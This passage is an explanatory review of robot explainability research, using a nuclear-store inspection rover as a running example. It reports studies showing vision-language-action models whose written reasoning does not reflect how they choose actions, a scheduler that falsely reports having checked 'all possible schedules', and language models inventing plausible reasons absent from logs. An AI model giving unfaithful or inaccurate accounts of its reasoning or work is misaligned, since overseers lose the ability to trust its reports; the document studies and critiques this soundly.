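Shorter explanations are an improvement only if people do better with them, so Winikoff also ran an online study. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. Of the 161 people who responded, Winikoff excluded 30 who failed at least one attention check and another 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, leaving 104.

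Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (*p* = 0.009), and median trust in the drone was 3.67 with contrastive explanations and 3.17 with full ones (*p* = 0.04). But participants did not rate contrastive explanations as better in quality or closer to the right level of detail. They reported better understanding in only one of the six scenarios (*p* = 0.04), which is weak evidence after six comparisons. When Winikoff showed them both kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

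One scenario in which people preferred the full explanation suggests why. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation addressed why it had not tossed the pancake instead. That explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, so it would not have answered a participant who was wondering "why now?" Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. Participants in this study couldn't, so the study may underestimate how well contrastive explanations work when they answer a question the person has asked.

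More troublingly, neither kind of explanation significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, participants who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than those who got none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce confidence. But the systems in these scenarios were behaving correctly, so the study can't show whether an explanation would help people notice a mistake, a benefit that would be worth some loss of confidence for the rover's operator.

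### Goals, conditions and length

Even a well-filtered explanation can emphasise either the robot's goal or the cause of its action. The rover could say that it was trying to get a reading from the next accessible waypoint, or that the obstacle made it change course.

In two small studies that Luckcuck and colleagues cite, people often preferred explanations that refer to the goal. Broekens and others (2010), with 30 participants, also found that for some behaviours it helped to mention the conditions that made the action possible. Stange and Kopp (2020), with 38 participants, found a preference for causal explanations that mention the intended goal, but cautioned that this could have been because these explanations were longer and more detailed than the others.

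Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite. They asked 33 people from academic institutions to imagine a kitchen robot doing something unexpected and to rate six possible explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness.

| What the explanation contained | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
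| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

The difference may come from what participants already knew. In one situation Wang and colleagues describe, a user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher without picking up any cups. If the robot says it is tidying away the cups, it only repeats the instruction. The useful information is that the dishwasher is closed and needs to be opened first. Someone who comes in halfway through and doesn't know about the instruction might find the goal much more useful. Winikoff's method would similarly leave out the goal, because it is common to what the robot did and what the user expected.

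Length may again have affected the ratings, because the two lowest-rated types were also very brief. It cannot account for all the differences, though, because the explanations with extensive beliefs or intentions contained more than those with just the key factors and still scored lower. The participants were also reading about a robot rather than working with one.

Wang and colleagues then wrote an algorithm to find the key factors. It collects the conditions attached to the current plan and to the larger plans that contain it, then searches for the next step that will change one of those conditions. For the dishwasher, it finds that the door is closed and that the robot is about to open it. The algorithm suits the rover's detour less well, because the rover drives around the obstacle and never removes it. When no later step changes a relevant condition, the algorithm returns all the remaining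 steps in the plan, and participants rated that kind of padding slightly lower. Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm in a simulated household but have not yet tested its explanations on people.

### When there are no beliefs to store

All of these methods need an agent with explicit beliefs and plans. A robot that learned its behaviour by trial and error or from demonstrations may have neither.

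*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for robots that learn from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. Such a robot often chooses the action with the highest Q-value, an estimate of the reward that will follow. It could truthfully say that it turned left because that action had a Q-value of −0.181, but this would mean nothing to most people. Cruz and colleagues express the choice as a probability of success, so the robot can say that turning left has a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal.

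The simplest of their three methods counts past attempts:

*P*<sub>s</sub> = *T*<sub>s</sub> / *T*<sub>t</sub>

Here *T*<sub>t</sub> is the number of times the robot took an action in a given state, and *T*<sub>s</sub> is the number of those times that were part of a successful run. If the robot turned left at one spot 1,000 times and 736 of those turns were part of successful runs, the result is 73.6%. Storing these counts takes a lot of memory, so the other two methods either learn the probability during training or estimate it from the Q-values. Cruz and colleagues tested the calculations in simulation but had not yet built software to turn them into explanations.

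An operator could use these numbers to compare two routes, but couldn't tell from them what lowered the chance of success on the route to B. An operator deciding whether to go and move something would still have to find the obstacle.

### Language models that answer from logs

Another approach is to record whatever a robot does and have a language model answer questions about the record. Wachowiak and colleagues describe a system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and others that stores the robot's log in a database, where each entry has a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the entries whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the language model summarises them in an answer. This avoids giving the model a log too long for it to handle. Other systems described in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) detect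 key events automatically and store a memory of each, including the robot's internal state and relevant facts about its surroundings.

The flexible wording is useful, especially because most of the questions people ask don't begin with "why". But a language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not the log contains one. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without the relevant data, the model may produce statistically likely phrases unrelated to what the robot did. Suppose the rover's log records the drive to C but not the belief about the obstacle. The model was trained on many texts in which robots change course to avoid obstacles or save power. It could give either reason, and the operator couldn't tell that the reason didn't come from the log. The reason might also happen to be correct, which would make people more likely to believe the model next time.

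Better logging reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The retrieval step looks for log entries that resemble the question, and these don't always record what caused the action. A question about Waypoint B might bring up an earlier fault there, which the model could use to construct a believable but false explanation. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) raises a related objection about robots controlled by behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's checks and actions in a branching structure. Even when the prompt includes the tree and its current state, the language model's explanation isn't guaranteed to match how the tree reached its decision. The paper proposes deriving the explanation from the tree's structure instead.

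For the rover, it is safer to have the Explainer select the causes from the trace and to use the language model only to phrase them. If the trace contains no cause, the rover should say so.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are neural networks that take camera images and written instructions and produce movements. Some also write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not remove the need for a separate explainer. It is another output of the network, and the movement may or may not depend on it. The rover's trace looks similar, but it records the steps by which the agent chose its plan.

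Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. For 200 driving scenes, their annotator compared the reasoning of Alpamayo, a driving model, before and after further training by reinforcement learning. After that training, the model often planned a better path even where its written reasoning was unchanged or worse.

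Reasoning that matches the action isn't necessarily faithful either. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could write a consistent account without using that text to compute its action. Testing this requires changing the text and seeing whether the action changes. *Fast ECoT* (2025) does a version of this by making a robot act after only part of its reasoning. If the action differs from the one it would have taken after the full reasoning, the missing part presumably mattered. But this doesn't show whether the robot needed what the text said or only needed some text to be there.

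Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning of four driving models, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning moved the path by an average of about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it by about 16% as much. These models' paths apparently depended on having some reasoning text in place, but only slightly on its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning, at 14% to 19%.

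Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went in the direction stated in their text when the text was left unedited. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly less than half. Alpamayo-1.5 therefore contradicted its text more often, even though its path depended most on that text, while AutoVLA's path usually matched its text even though editing the text made little difference. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could explain the match by determining both the text and the path. The result for Alpamayo-1.5 may look worse than it is, because direction was judged by where the path ended, so a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left could count as going left.

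*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker connection between reasoning and movement in DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm. When its reasoning stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the remaining 76.1% of cases, it moved by no more than 2 mm. In some of those cases the arm might still have been approaching the object, but the opposite movements are harder to explain.

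Correcting the text did not help the arm complete more tasks either. Karnik and colleagues built a second model that steers the robot's reasoning towards correct statements as the robot generates it. The share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by another AI model, but the share of tasks completed went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a separate test of 100 tasks, the arm succeeded in 86 with its own reasoning, 90 with gibberish in its place and 91 with no reasoning, but these differences were not statistically significant. A user would therefore learn very little from the text about why this robot had opened its gripper.

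The same steering did help Alpamayo 1.5, reducing the share of 300 difficult simulated drives that had a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. The driving model was unchanged, so the edited reasoning must have affected how it drove. Karnik and colleagues also report that, with steering, the car slowed by a total of 24.0 m/s after 6,066 statements about braking, compared with 8.4 m/s after 2,701 statements without it. If these are simple sums, the average slowdown was less than half a centimetre per second per statement, perhaps because the car had often stopped already. The collision figures are better evidence. They show that the reasoning influences the driving overall, but not that any particular sentence explains a particular manoeuvre.

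Foutter and colleagues have tried to train for faithfulness directly. They built a critic, called Pinocchio, that checks whether a driving model's description fits the scene and whether each reasoning step and the final path follow from what came before. They rewarded the model for passing these checks. By their measure, faithfulness improved by 4% over a method that only rewards agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18% over one that only rewards accurate paths. The model also responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare situations that they had edited into the images. These results are promising, but the critic can only check for consistency. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still choose its path without using the text.

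## Explaining what the robot will not or cannot do

In the other question that Luckcuck and colleagues put to the rover, a nuclear inspector asks, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The inspector wants to know whether the rover would break a safety rule if told to. Waypoint X is too close to a drum. The rover has never tried to go there, so its reasoning trace doesn't contain the answer and the Explainer has to use a dry run.

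### The dry run

In work by Luckcuck and colleagues, the Explainer sends "go to Waypoint X" to the agent, which tries to follow the matching plan and fails. The Explainer then uses the agent's feedback to answer that the rover cannot go there because its map shows Waypoint X closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go.

With some invented figures, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What happens in the software |
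|---|---|
| Find the plan | The Explainer matches the instruction to the plan "drive to a waypoint" and fills in X |
| Check the conditions | X is on the map: true. Battery above 30%: true. Route clear: true. X at least 1 m from every drum: false |
| Catch the failure | The agent reports the false condition and the belief behind it: the map puts X 0.6 m from Drum 14 |
| Report | The Explainer puts the condition and the belief into words |

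An ordinary BDI agent can't do this, because it considers a plan only when it might carry it out. Luckcuck and colleagues expect that programmers would have to modify the agent so the Explainer can find the right plan and trigger the agent's reasoning. They cite Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in which a robot's software replicated the agent's reasoning internally to assess the ethical consequences of its actions.

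The modification also has to keep the agent's commands from reaching the motors. If the inspector is mistaken and Waypoint X is far enough from the drums, all the conditions would hold, and without that block the question would make the rover drive off.

The agent should also check every condition, even after one has failed. If a trolley is blocking the route to X, an agent that stops at the first false condition will report only the trolley. The inspector would not learn about the distance rule and might think the rover would go to X once someone moved the trolley.

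### Four reasons for not acting

The trolley and the distance rule both stop the rover, but the asker should respond to them differently. A robot may fail to act because it physically cannot, a precondition is not currently met, a rule forbids the action, or another goal takes priority. The table shows how the rover might explain each reason.

| Reason | Illustrative answer | What the asker can do |
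|---|---|---|
| Physically unable | I can't turn the drum around because I have no arm. | Send a person or another robot |
| Precondition unmet | I can't enter Bay 3 because the door is closed. | Open the door, or ask again later |
| Forbidden by a rule | I'm not allowed to go to Waypoint X because it is 0.6 m from a drum and I must stay at least 1 m away. | Choose another place to measure, or ask whoever is responsible for the rule |
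| Outranked by another goal | I'm finishing the patrol first, and can go to Waypoint D at 11:20. | Wait, or change the order of tasks |

If a robot answers only "I can't", the asker doesn't know whether it is unable to act or refusing to. The patrol robot in Huntington Park was physically unable to call the police through its button, so the useful next step was to phone them.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015) proposed a similar list of tests that a robot should apply to a command before accepting it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) summarises the tests as whether the robot knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether its other goals and the timing allow it, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether the task would violate a norm. The table above has no entry for social role. That test would cover one of the paper's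 examples, a cleaning robot that leaves a spill because another robot is responsible for that floor.

Slavkovik and colleagues are mainly interested in when a person should be able to override a refusal:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
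| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

They argue that the user may override a refusal that protects the user but not one that protects other people, because other people can't consent to a risk in the way the user can. But they apply this inconsistently. In one of their examples, a robot guide dog refuses to cross on a green light because a driver is running the red. They first say that the owner should have no choice in such a case, and later that users should be able to override refusals made for their own safety. The example seems to support the earlier view, at least if the owner is blind and there is no time to tell them about the car.

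The rover's distance rule also shows that one refusal can fall into two rows of the table. Going too close to a drum might damage it and endanger workers, so the operator can't override the refusal. If the rule is also a legal condition of running the store, the refusal also falls into the row that lets the operator override it by accepting liability. For a waste store the stricter row has to apply, because accepting liability does nothing to protect the workers.

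The reason for refusing also determines what the robot has to show. Slavkovik and colleagues want a record of what the robot tried and observed if a task is infeasible, a safety analysis if it is unsafe, and details of the robot's other responsibilities if those take priority. If a norm forbids the task, the robot should state the norm and the reason for it. As with the rule against collisions in the previous section, the programmers would have to store that reason, because a dry run finds only the failed condition.

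A refusal is more useful if it comes with an alternative. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots in everyday situations, includes tests in which the robot must reach a goal while keeping a household rule. The robot fails if it breaks the rule, refuses or does nothing. The rover could similarly offer to take its reading from the nearest point that is at least 1 m from any drum.

### When no single condition is to blame

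Sometimes a robot can do each part of a request but not all of them together. An operator might ask the rover to visit six more waypoints, stay out of high-radiation areas and return before its battery runs out. The rover could do any two of these but not all three. Every condition for each plan is met at the start, so the software has to plan ahead to find the problem.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that answers such questions by identifying conflicting goals. If the user asks why a task is unsolvable, the system lists sets of goals that cannot all be met. If the user asks how to make it solvable, it lists sets of goals to give up. For example, the rover could offer to drop two waypoints or to pass through a high-radiation area. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so a complete list could be too long to read.

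In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) look instead for a necessary step that the robot can't complete. In their example, a user wants a taxi for four people, but new city regulations limit each taxi to two passengers. Every plan must include a moment when the taxi holds three passengers, so the system can point to that moment as the step it can't complete.

An unsolvable problem has no plan whose steps could be used in an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore remove details, such as the taxi's passenger limit, until the problem becomes solvable. They find the steps that every plan for the simplified problem must include, then restore the details and report the first of these steps that has become impossible. The restored details are also probably what the user didn't know.

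In an online study of whether people like such explanations, participants saw a dialogue about moving a package. In one comparison, 94.8% of 39 participants preferred a short explanation to a list of three failed plans. In another, 75.4% of 60 participants chose an explanation that named the impossible step over one that only described how a single plan failed. But two of the three options named the step, so random choices would have produced about 67%. The study is therefore stronger evidence for keeping the explanation short than for naming the step.

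Explanations can also take too long to produce. On standard planning problems, the average time ranged from 0.8 seconds for an elevator problem to 365 seconds for a rover problem. An inspector could wait six minutes, but an operator who has to make a decision often couldn't. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), how to explain why a problem has no solution is still largely an open question, and most existing work concerns classical planning, which leaves out gradual changes such as a battery running down.

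### Why the shopping robot leaves one item behind

A robot can also be able to do what someone wants but refuse because of a more important rule. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that shops for its owner. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot has enough money for either but not both. It has two rules, written in temporal logic, which can express when a statement must be true:

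(1) ∀*x*. **F**(holding(*x*) ∧ leftStore)

(2) ∀*x*. **G**¬(holding(*x*) ∧ ¬bought(*x*) ∧ leftStore)

Here ∀*x* means "for every item *x*", **F** means "now or at some later time", **G** means "now and at all later times", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Rule 1 requires the robot to leave the shop with every item. Rule 2 forbids it from ever being outside the shop with an item it hasn't bought.

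The robot can't satisfy both, so it counts how many items violate each rule. These are its main options:

| What the robot does | Violations of rule 1 | Violations of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses and leaves the watch | 1 | 0 |
| Takes both and pays only for the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Takes both and pays for neither | 0 | 2 |
| Leaves with nothing | 2 | 0 |

Rule 2 has a higher priority (1) than rule 1 (0), and no number of violations of a lower-priority rule can justify a single violation of a higher-priority one. The robot therefore rules out both kinds of theft before it considers rule 1. Buying one item is then better than leaving with nothing, because it leaves only one item behind. Buying the watch instead of the glasses would score the same, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

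Each rule also has a weight of 1, but weights matter only between rules of equal priority. For such rules, the robot multiplies the number of violations of each rule by its weight, adds the results and prefers the lower total. If rules 1 and 2 had the same priority, buying one item and stealing the other would give a total of 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1. Buying one and leaving the other would also give 1, so the robot would have no reason to prefer leaving the second item to stealing it.

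The same comparison produces the explanations. If someone asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the software finds the best course of action that would let the robot do so, which is to pick up both items, pay for the watch and leave. The robot replies that it could have done this, but "that would have broken more important rules". If asked how that would have been worse, it says that leaving with glasses it had not paid for is worse than leaving without the watch.

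When asked why it didn't buy everything, the robot replies only that this was impossible, because its software finds no course of action in which it does. The owner could solve the problem by giving it more money, but wouldn't learn that from the answer. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't yet reason about why something is impossible. It can distinguish forbidden actions from impossible ones, but it can't distinguish actions that are impossible only because a precondition is unmet from those the robot can never perform.

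These questions concern a finished trip, but the robot can also answer hypothetical ones. If the user tells it to suppose that it did not have to leave with everything, it replies that it would simply have left the shop. If the user then says "make it so", the robot drops the rule. This is a convenient way to correct its rules, but the published dialogues include no check on who is speaking. The rover would need such a check, because otherwise anyone who could ask about the distance rule could also remove it.

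The method also assumes that the robot's actions always have the expected effects and that the robot can observe everything relevant. Neither is true of a rover with imperfect sensors, and Arnold and colleagues say that dropping both assumptions is pivotal to using the method on a physical robot.

In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) use a similar comparison for a program that schedules nurses under twenty policies, each with a penalty for violations. When someone asks why Howard didn't get the day shift on 8 February, the software forces that assignment, runs the scheduler again and reports which policies the new schedule violates. In this case, Yanni would have to work a night shift even though she prefers days.

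Penalties allow trade-offs that strict priorities rule out. The penalty for violating a nurse's preference is 3 points, and the penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 plus the number of missing nurses. If the scheduler minimizes the total, it would leave a shift one nurse short, a penalty of 6, to avoid violating three preferences, a penalty of 9. This may be tolerable in a hospital rota with a separate rule against empty shifts, but a rover should not go too close to a drum just to satisfy several minor goals.

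Howard's example also contains an unfaithful explanation. The software stopped the search after five seconds, before it had finished, and used the latest schedule it had found. It still reported that "all possible schedules" with Howard on the day shift would violate policies, which it had not established. It added that other schedules might violate different policies, but did not mention that one of them might violate none. An accurate explanation would have said that the scheduler had found no better schedule in five seconds.

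### How people respond

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the shopping robot's explanations on 89 people recruited online. Each participant read five transcripts of a person questioning the robot, all from one of three conditions. One group read the full explanations in natural English. The "surface" group read the same content with the logical formulas translated almost word for word, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". The "content" group read brief answers written by the researchers, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", with no follow-up.

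After each transcript, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it made decisions, and whether they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way.

| Rating | Full explanation against surface condition | Full explanation against content condition |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the robot communicated | *p* < .001 | *p* < .001 |
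| Understood how it made decisions | *p* < .001 | *p* = .001 |
| Trusted it to obey norms | *p* = .004 | *p* = .060 |

All the differences favoured the full explanations. Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that these led to more trust than both alternatives, but the difference from the content condition fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Trust was clearly higher only in comparison with wording that is barely English, which is a weak test. The better result is that people felt they understood the robot's decisions more when it named its rules and described the alternative. However, they only rated their own understanding and did not have to predict what the robot would do.

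The survey by Merhout and Inclezan was much smaller, with 12 participants. Nine said the explanation of Howard's schedule made sense straight away, but five wanted more information.

A robot can also say what would have changed its decision, which is called a counterfactual explanation. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* defines this as a reason paired with a change that would have led to the other outcome. For example, a robot might say that it ended a task because its user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the last part if the level had been 0.7 or lower.

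In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested such explanations outside the laboratory. They left a robot unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. It tried to start conversations with passers-by, choosing whom to greet based on how engaged they seemed and its camera's detection confidence. The software explained the robot's actual decisions in real time by changing one variable at a time in a causal model until it found a threshold beyond which the robot would have chosen differently.

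The 92 participants had walked up to the robot. Some read only what it had done, some also read a reason, such as "because they were looking at me", and some read the reason and what the robot would have done otherwise. They then had to predict its choice in a hypothetical situation, which is close to what the inspector wants to do with the rover. Love and colleagues scored a correct answer as 1, "I don't know" as 0 and a wrong answer as −1.

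| What participants read | Number of people | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 30 | 0.06 |
| The decision and a reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| The decision, a reason and a counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

Love and colleagues report that giving a reason significantly improved predictions, but adding the counterfactual significantly worsened them. They suggest that the longer text may have been too much to take in, or that people may have read it as a statement of whom the robot would have preferred to talk to.

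I would treat both effects as tentative.

The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.9. The 0.17-point advantage of giving a reason is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.23 when calculated from the reported figures. The 0.20-point drop from adding the counterfactual is also smaller than its standard error. The reported significance therefore depends on the regression model, and a simple comparison of the means would not support it.

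Even if the drop is real, the rover can still have good reason to use counterfactuals. Someone who has to predict a robot's behaviour might do better with only the reason. But an operator who wants the rover to enter Bay 3 needs to know what would change the answer, which the rover can explain by saying "I could enter if the door were open."

### Whether asking the robot shows that it is safe

Luckcuck and colleagues suggest using dry runs as safety tests. Before connecting the agent to the rover, engineers could run it in a simulated environment, ask it about each safety rule, and check that it refuses for the right reason. This would catch some mistakes, but each dry run shows only what the agent would do in one state.

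Suppose the programmers included the distance condition in the plan for driving to a waypoint but forgot it in the plan for returning to the charger when the battery is low. If the inspector asks about Waypoint X while the battery is at 71%, the rover will correctly refuse to go there. It might still drive much too close to the same drum on its way to the charger. To find the mistake, the inspector would have to ask the right question about the plan for returning to the charger, in a state where the battery is low. An agent with only 20 true-or-false beliefs could have up to 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations of them.

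Model-checking software covers these states systematically by exploring every state a program can reach and testing whether a stated property holds in all of them. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend Agent Java PathFinder, which can check agents written in the GWENDOLEN language. It checks the code the agent will run in advance, so it doesn't slow the rover down. Engineers could have it check that the agent never chooses a route that it believes passes within 1 m of a drum. If the low-battery plan could break this rule, the checker would find the violation.

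It would do so only if the engineers' model of the environment allowed the battery to run low. The checker needs such a model to determine what information could reach the agent. If the engineers assume in the model that the drums never move, a successful check does not show what the agent would do after someone moves one.

A successful check also doesn't explain its result. *Explainable Planning* (2017) makes this point about a related use of model checking, where the software proves that no plan exists by showing that the goal is false in every reachable state. The proof doesn't explain why the goal can't be reached. The inspector would therefore benefit from both the model checker, to show that the agent always follows the rule, and the dry run, to show how the rule applies to Waypoint X.

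Both methods concern the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If the rover's estimate of its position is wrong by half a metre, the agent could pass every test and still drive too close to a drum. Someone therefore also has to check the map and the rover's estimated position against the actual store.

Learned components have the same problem. If an image classifier detects the drums, a model checker can verify that the agent responds correctly to every output the classifier might give. It can't determine how often the classifier will miss a drum, so engineers have to measure that with test images.

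If the robot's decision-making is itself learned, there may be no rule for a dry run to reveal. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains why a group of agents doesn't do a task by comparing the user's situation with cases in which they did. A typical answer is that another task "may" need to be completed first. "May" is appropriate because a difference between the cases might not be the reason the task wasn't done, but an inspector couldn't accept such an answer as evidence that a robot will keep away from the drums.

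### Whether an explanation helps people get round the rule

When a robot explains a refusal, it tells people what is stopping it, and some may use this to get around the rule. If the rover says that its map puts Waypoint X 0.6 m from Drum 14, an operator in a hurry could move X on the map without moving anything in the store. The rover would then find all its conditions met and drive there. A counterfactual explanation makes this even easier because it states exactly what would have to change.

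The robot explains an unmet precondition so that the operator can fix it. If a door is closed, for example, the operator should open it, because the closed door isn't there as a safeguard. When a safety rule stops the robot, it matters whether the person changes the facts or only the robot's record of them. Having trained staff move a hazardous drum would remove the danger, while editing the map would only hide the danger from the robot.

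It makes more sense to have the rover explain the distance rule, and to restrict who can edit the map, than to have it say only "not permitted". With only that answer, the operator may assume that the rover is faulty and drive it to X by remote control, which is more dangerous than a correct refusal. The inspector couldn't tell whether the rover had applied the distance rule or refused for an unrelated reason. Keeping the rule secret would also protect very little, since trained operators presumably know the minimum distance already.

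For overrides, Slavkovik and colleagues similarly propose one channel for the robot's justification and another in which the user proves their authority and accepts liability. For the rover, the second channel could also record who changed the map or a rule, and when. If the rover refused a request on Monday and accepted it on Tuesday, an inspector could then see whether its answer changed because someone had moved the drum or edited the map.

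The wording of a refusal may also affect how seriously people take the rule. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) warns that a robot can give the wrong impression of its moral intentions and so weaken people's own norms. For example, if an operator gives an ambiguous instruction and the rover asks which of two forbidden waypoints they mean, the rover implies that it would go to either. The paper proposes that the robot simulate the possible interpretations and check that they are permissible before mentioning them. It also cites a finding that people like a robot less when the politeness of its refusal doesn't match the seriousness of the violation.

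We do not yet know how often explanations lead people to circumvent a rule. Kasenberg and colleagues asked whether participants trusted the robot to obey norms, and Love and colleagues asked participants to predict the robot's choices, but neither study gave participants a reason to want the robot to break a rule. A study could offer operators a bonus for finishing an inspection quickly, then compare how many edit the map after a full explanation with how many edit it after a bare refusal.

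## How much to say when time is short

An inspector who asks about Waypoint X can usually wait for a full answer, but an operator who sees the rover turn towards a place where someone is working may have only a few seconds. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that a robot should give less detail in an emergency, so that explaining doesn't use up the time people need to avert the danger. They credit the point to a 2022 research roadmap by Brunotte and others, *Quo Vadis, Explainability?* Even in normal operation, they add, too much detail can delay an operator's decision at a critical moment.

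The rover could give less detail by leaving out the figures, leaving out one of its reasons, or replacing its reasons with a reassuring phrase. Arnold and colleagues rule out the last option. They accept that a person in the street or in a hospital room can't wait for a thorough audit of the robot's software, but they hold that nobody should be deceived by a slogan that has no connection to how the robot works.

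Suppose the rover turns away from high radiation and announces that it is "taking the safe route". The phrase is short, but the rover acted on a preference for avoiding radiation, not a rule about safe routes, and it may have checked nothing else about the new route. An operator who hears "safe" might not check whether anyone is in the way.

Arnold and colleagues describe their robot's replies as "accurate, but imprecise". Their shopping robot gives the real reason when it says that taking everything would have broken more important rules, but it doesn't name those rules.

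### Where the time goes

Before an explanation can help someone in a hurry, the Explainer has to compute it, and the person has to take it in and then act. Shorter wording reduces only the time the person needs to take it in.

Computing an answer can take almost no time if the Explainer only has to look up an entry in the reasoning trace, but it can also take longer than the emergency lasts. When Sreedharan and colleagues tested a method on unsolvable planning problems, its average time ranged from under a second to six minutes. Arnold and colleagues point out that explaining also competes with the robot's task for computing power, and they say their own method needs to be more efficient for real use. Their software stores the comparison behind each answer, so it doesn't have to repeat the work if the person asks for more. The rover's Explainer could go further and prepare a short answer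 whenever the agent changes its plan, before anyone asks.

A simple budget shows how few words may fit:

*n* = *r* × (*T* − *t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*<sub>a</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of words the robot can say, *r* is its speaking rate, *T* is the time until the event, *t*<sub>c</sub> is the time the robot needs to compute the answer, and *t*<sub>a</sub> is the time the person needs to respond.

Suppose the rover has turned away from Waypoint B and will enter Bay 3 in six seconds. The operator needs two seconds to decide and press the stop button, which leaves four for listening. If the rover answers at once and speaks at an assumed rate of 2.5 words per second (150 per minute), it has time for ten words, such as "High radiation near B. Taking the route through Bay 3." An operator who knows that a technician is in Bay 3 can then stop the rover.

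The answer given to the operator about the earlier detour, with its figure, threshold and note about overriding, is about 40 words long and would take 16 seconds to say. The rover would finish speaking ten seconds after it had entered the bay. That answer would suit an operator who had a minute to decide. The time the Explainer needs to compute an answer leaves even less time for speaking. If it needs one second, the rover can say only seven words, and if it needs four, the rover can't say anything.

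The budget also holds only if the operator is already listening and understands each word on hearing it. Text on a screen may be quicker to take in than speech, but reading it takes the operator's eyes off the camera feed.

People may not take in an explanation even when nobody is hurrying them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 283 people used advice from software that predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made their own prediction, saw the software's advice, and then made a final choice, with no time limit. Some saw no explanation, while others saw one presented as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. After allowing for other factors, people shown a text explanation took about four times as long over the final choice as people shown none, and people shown highlighting took slightly less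 than twice as long.

Even so, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The instruction was especially easy to miss because the task was easy and the software had agreed with everyone's first choice. In general, agreement cut the time people spent by almost half. People who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took longer, so a glance was apparently enough for many of the tasks, though it would not be enough to notice a warning in the third line of an explanation.

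The rover should therefore begin with what the operator most needs to act on. "Entering Bay 3. High radiation near B" is seven words long and mentions the bay in the first second or so, when the operator can still stop the rover.

### Instructions for getting past an obstacle

Few researchers have varied both how much a robot says and how much time people have. Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024) did so in *Levels of explanation*, with 60 engineering students who remotely operated a wheeled robot with a screen and cameras in a simulated clinic. The robot drove itself until it met an obstacle, then stopped and told the student how to steer around it. It then continued to a patient, and the student had to check the patient's vital signs and give treatment if necessary.

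Each student passed three obstacles, one at each level of detail, in an order that varied between students. Half the students had no time limit. The other half had 70 seconds for each obstacle, with a red timer counting down at the top of the screen.

The table shows what the robot said. The word counts cover only the instructions for passing the obstacle, and the speaking times use the same assumed rate as the budget above.

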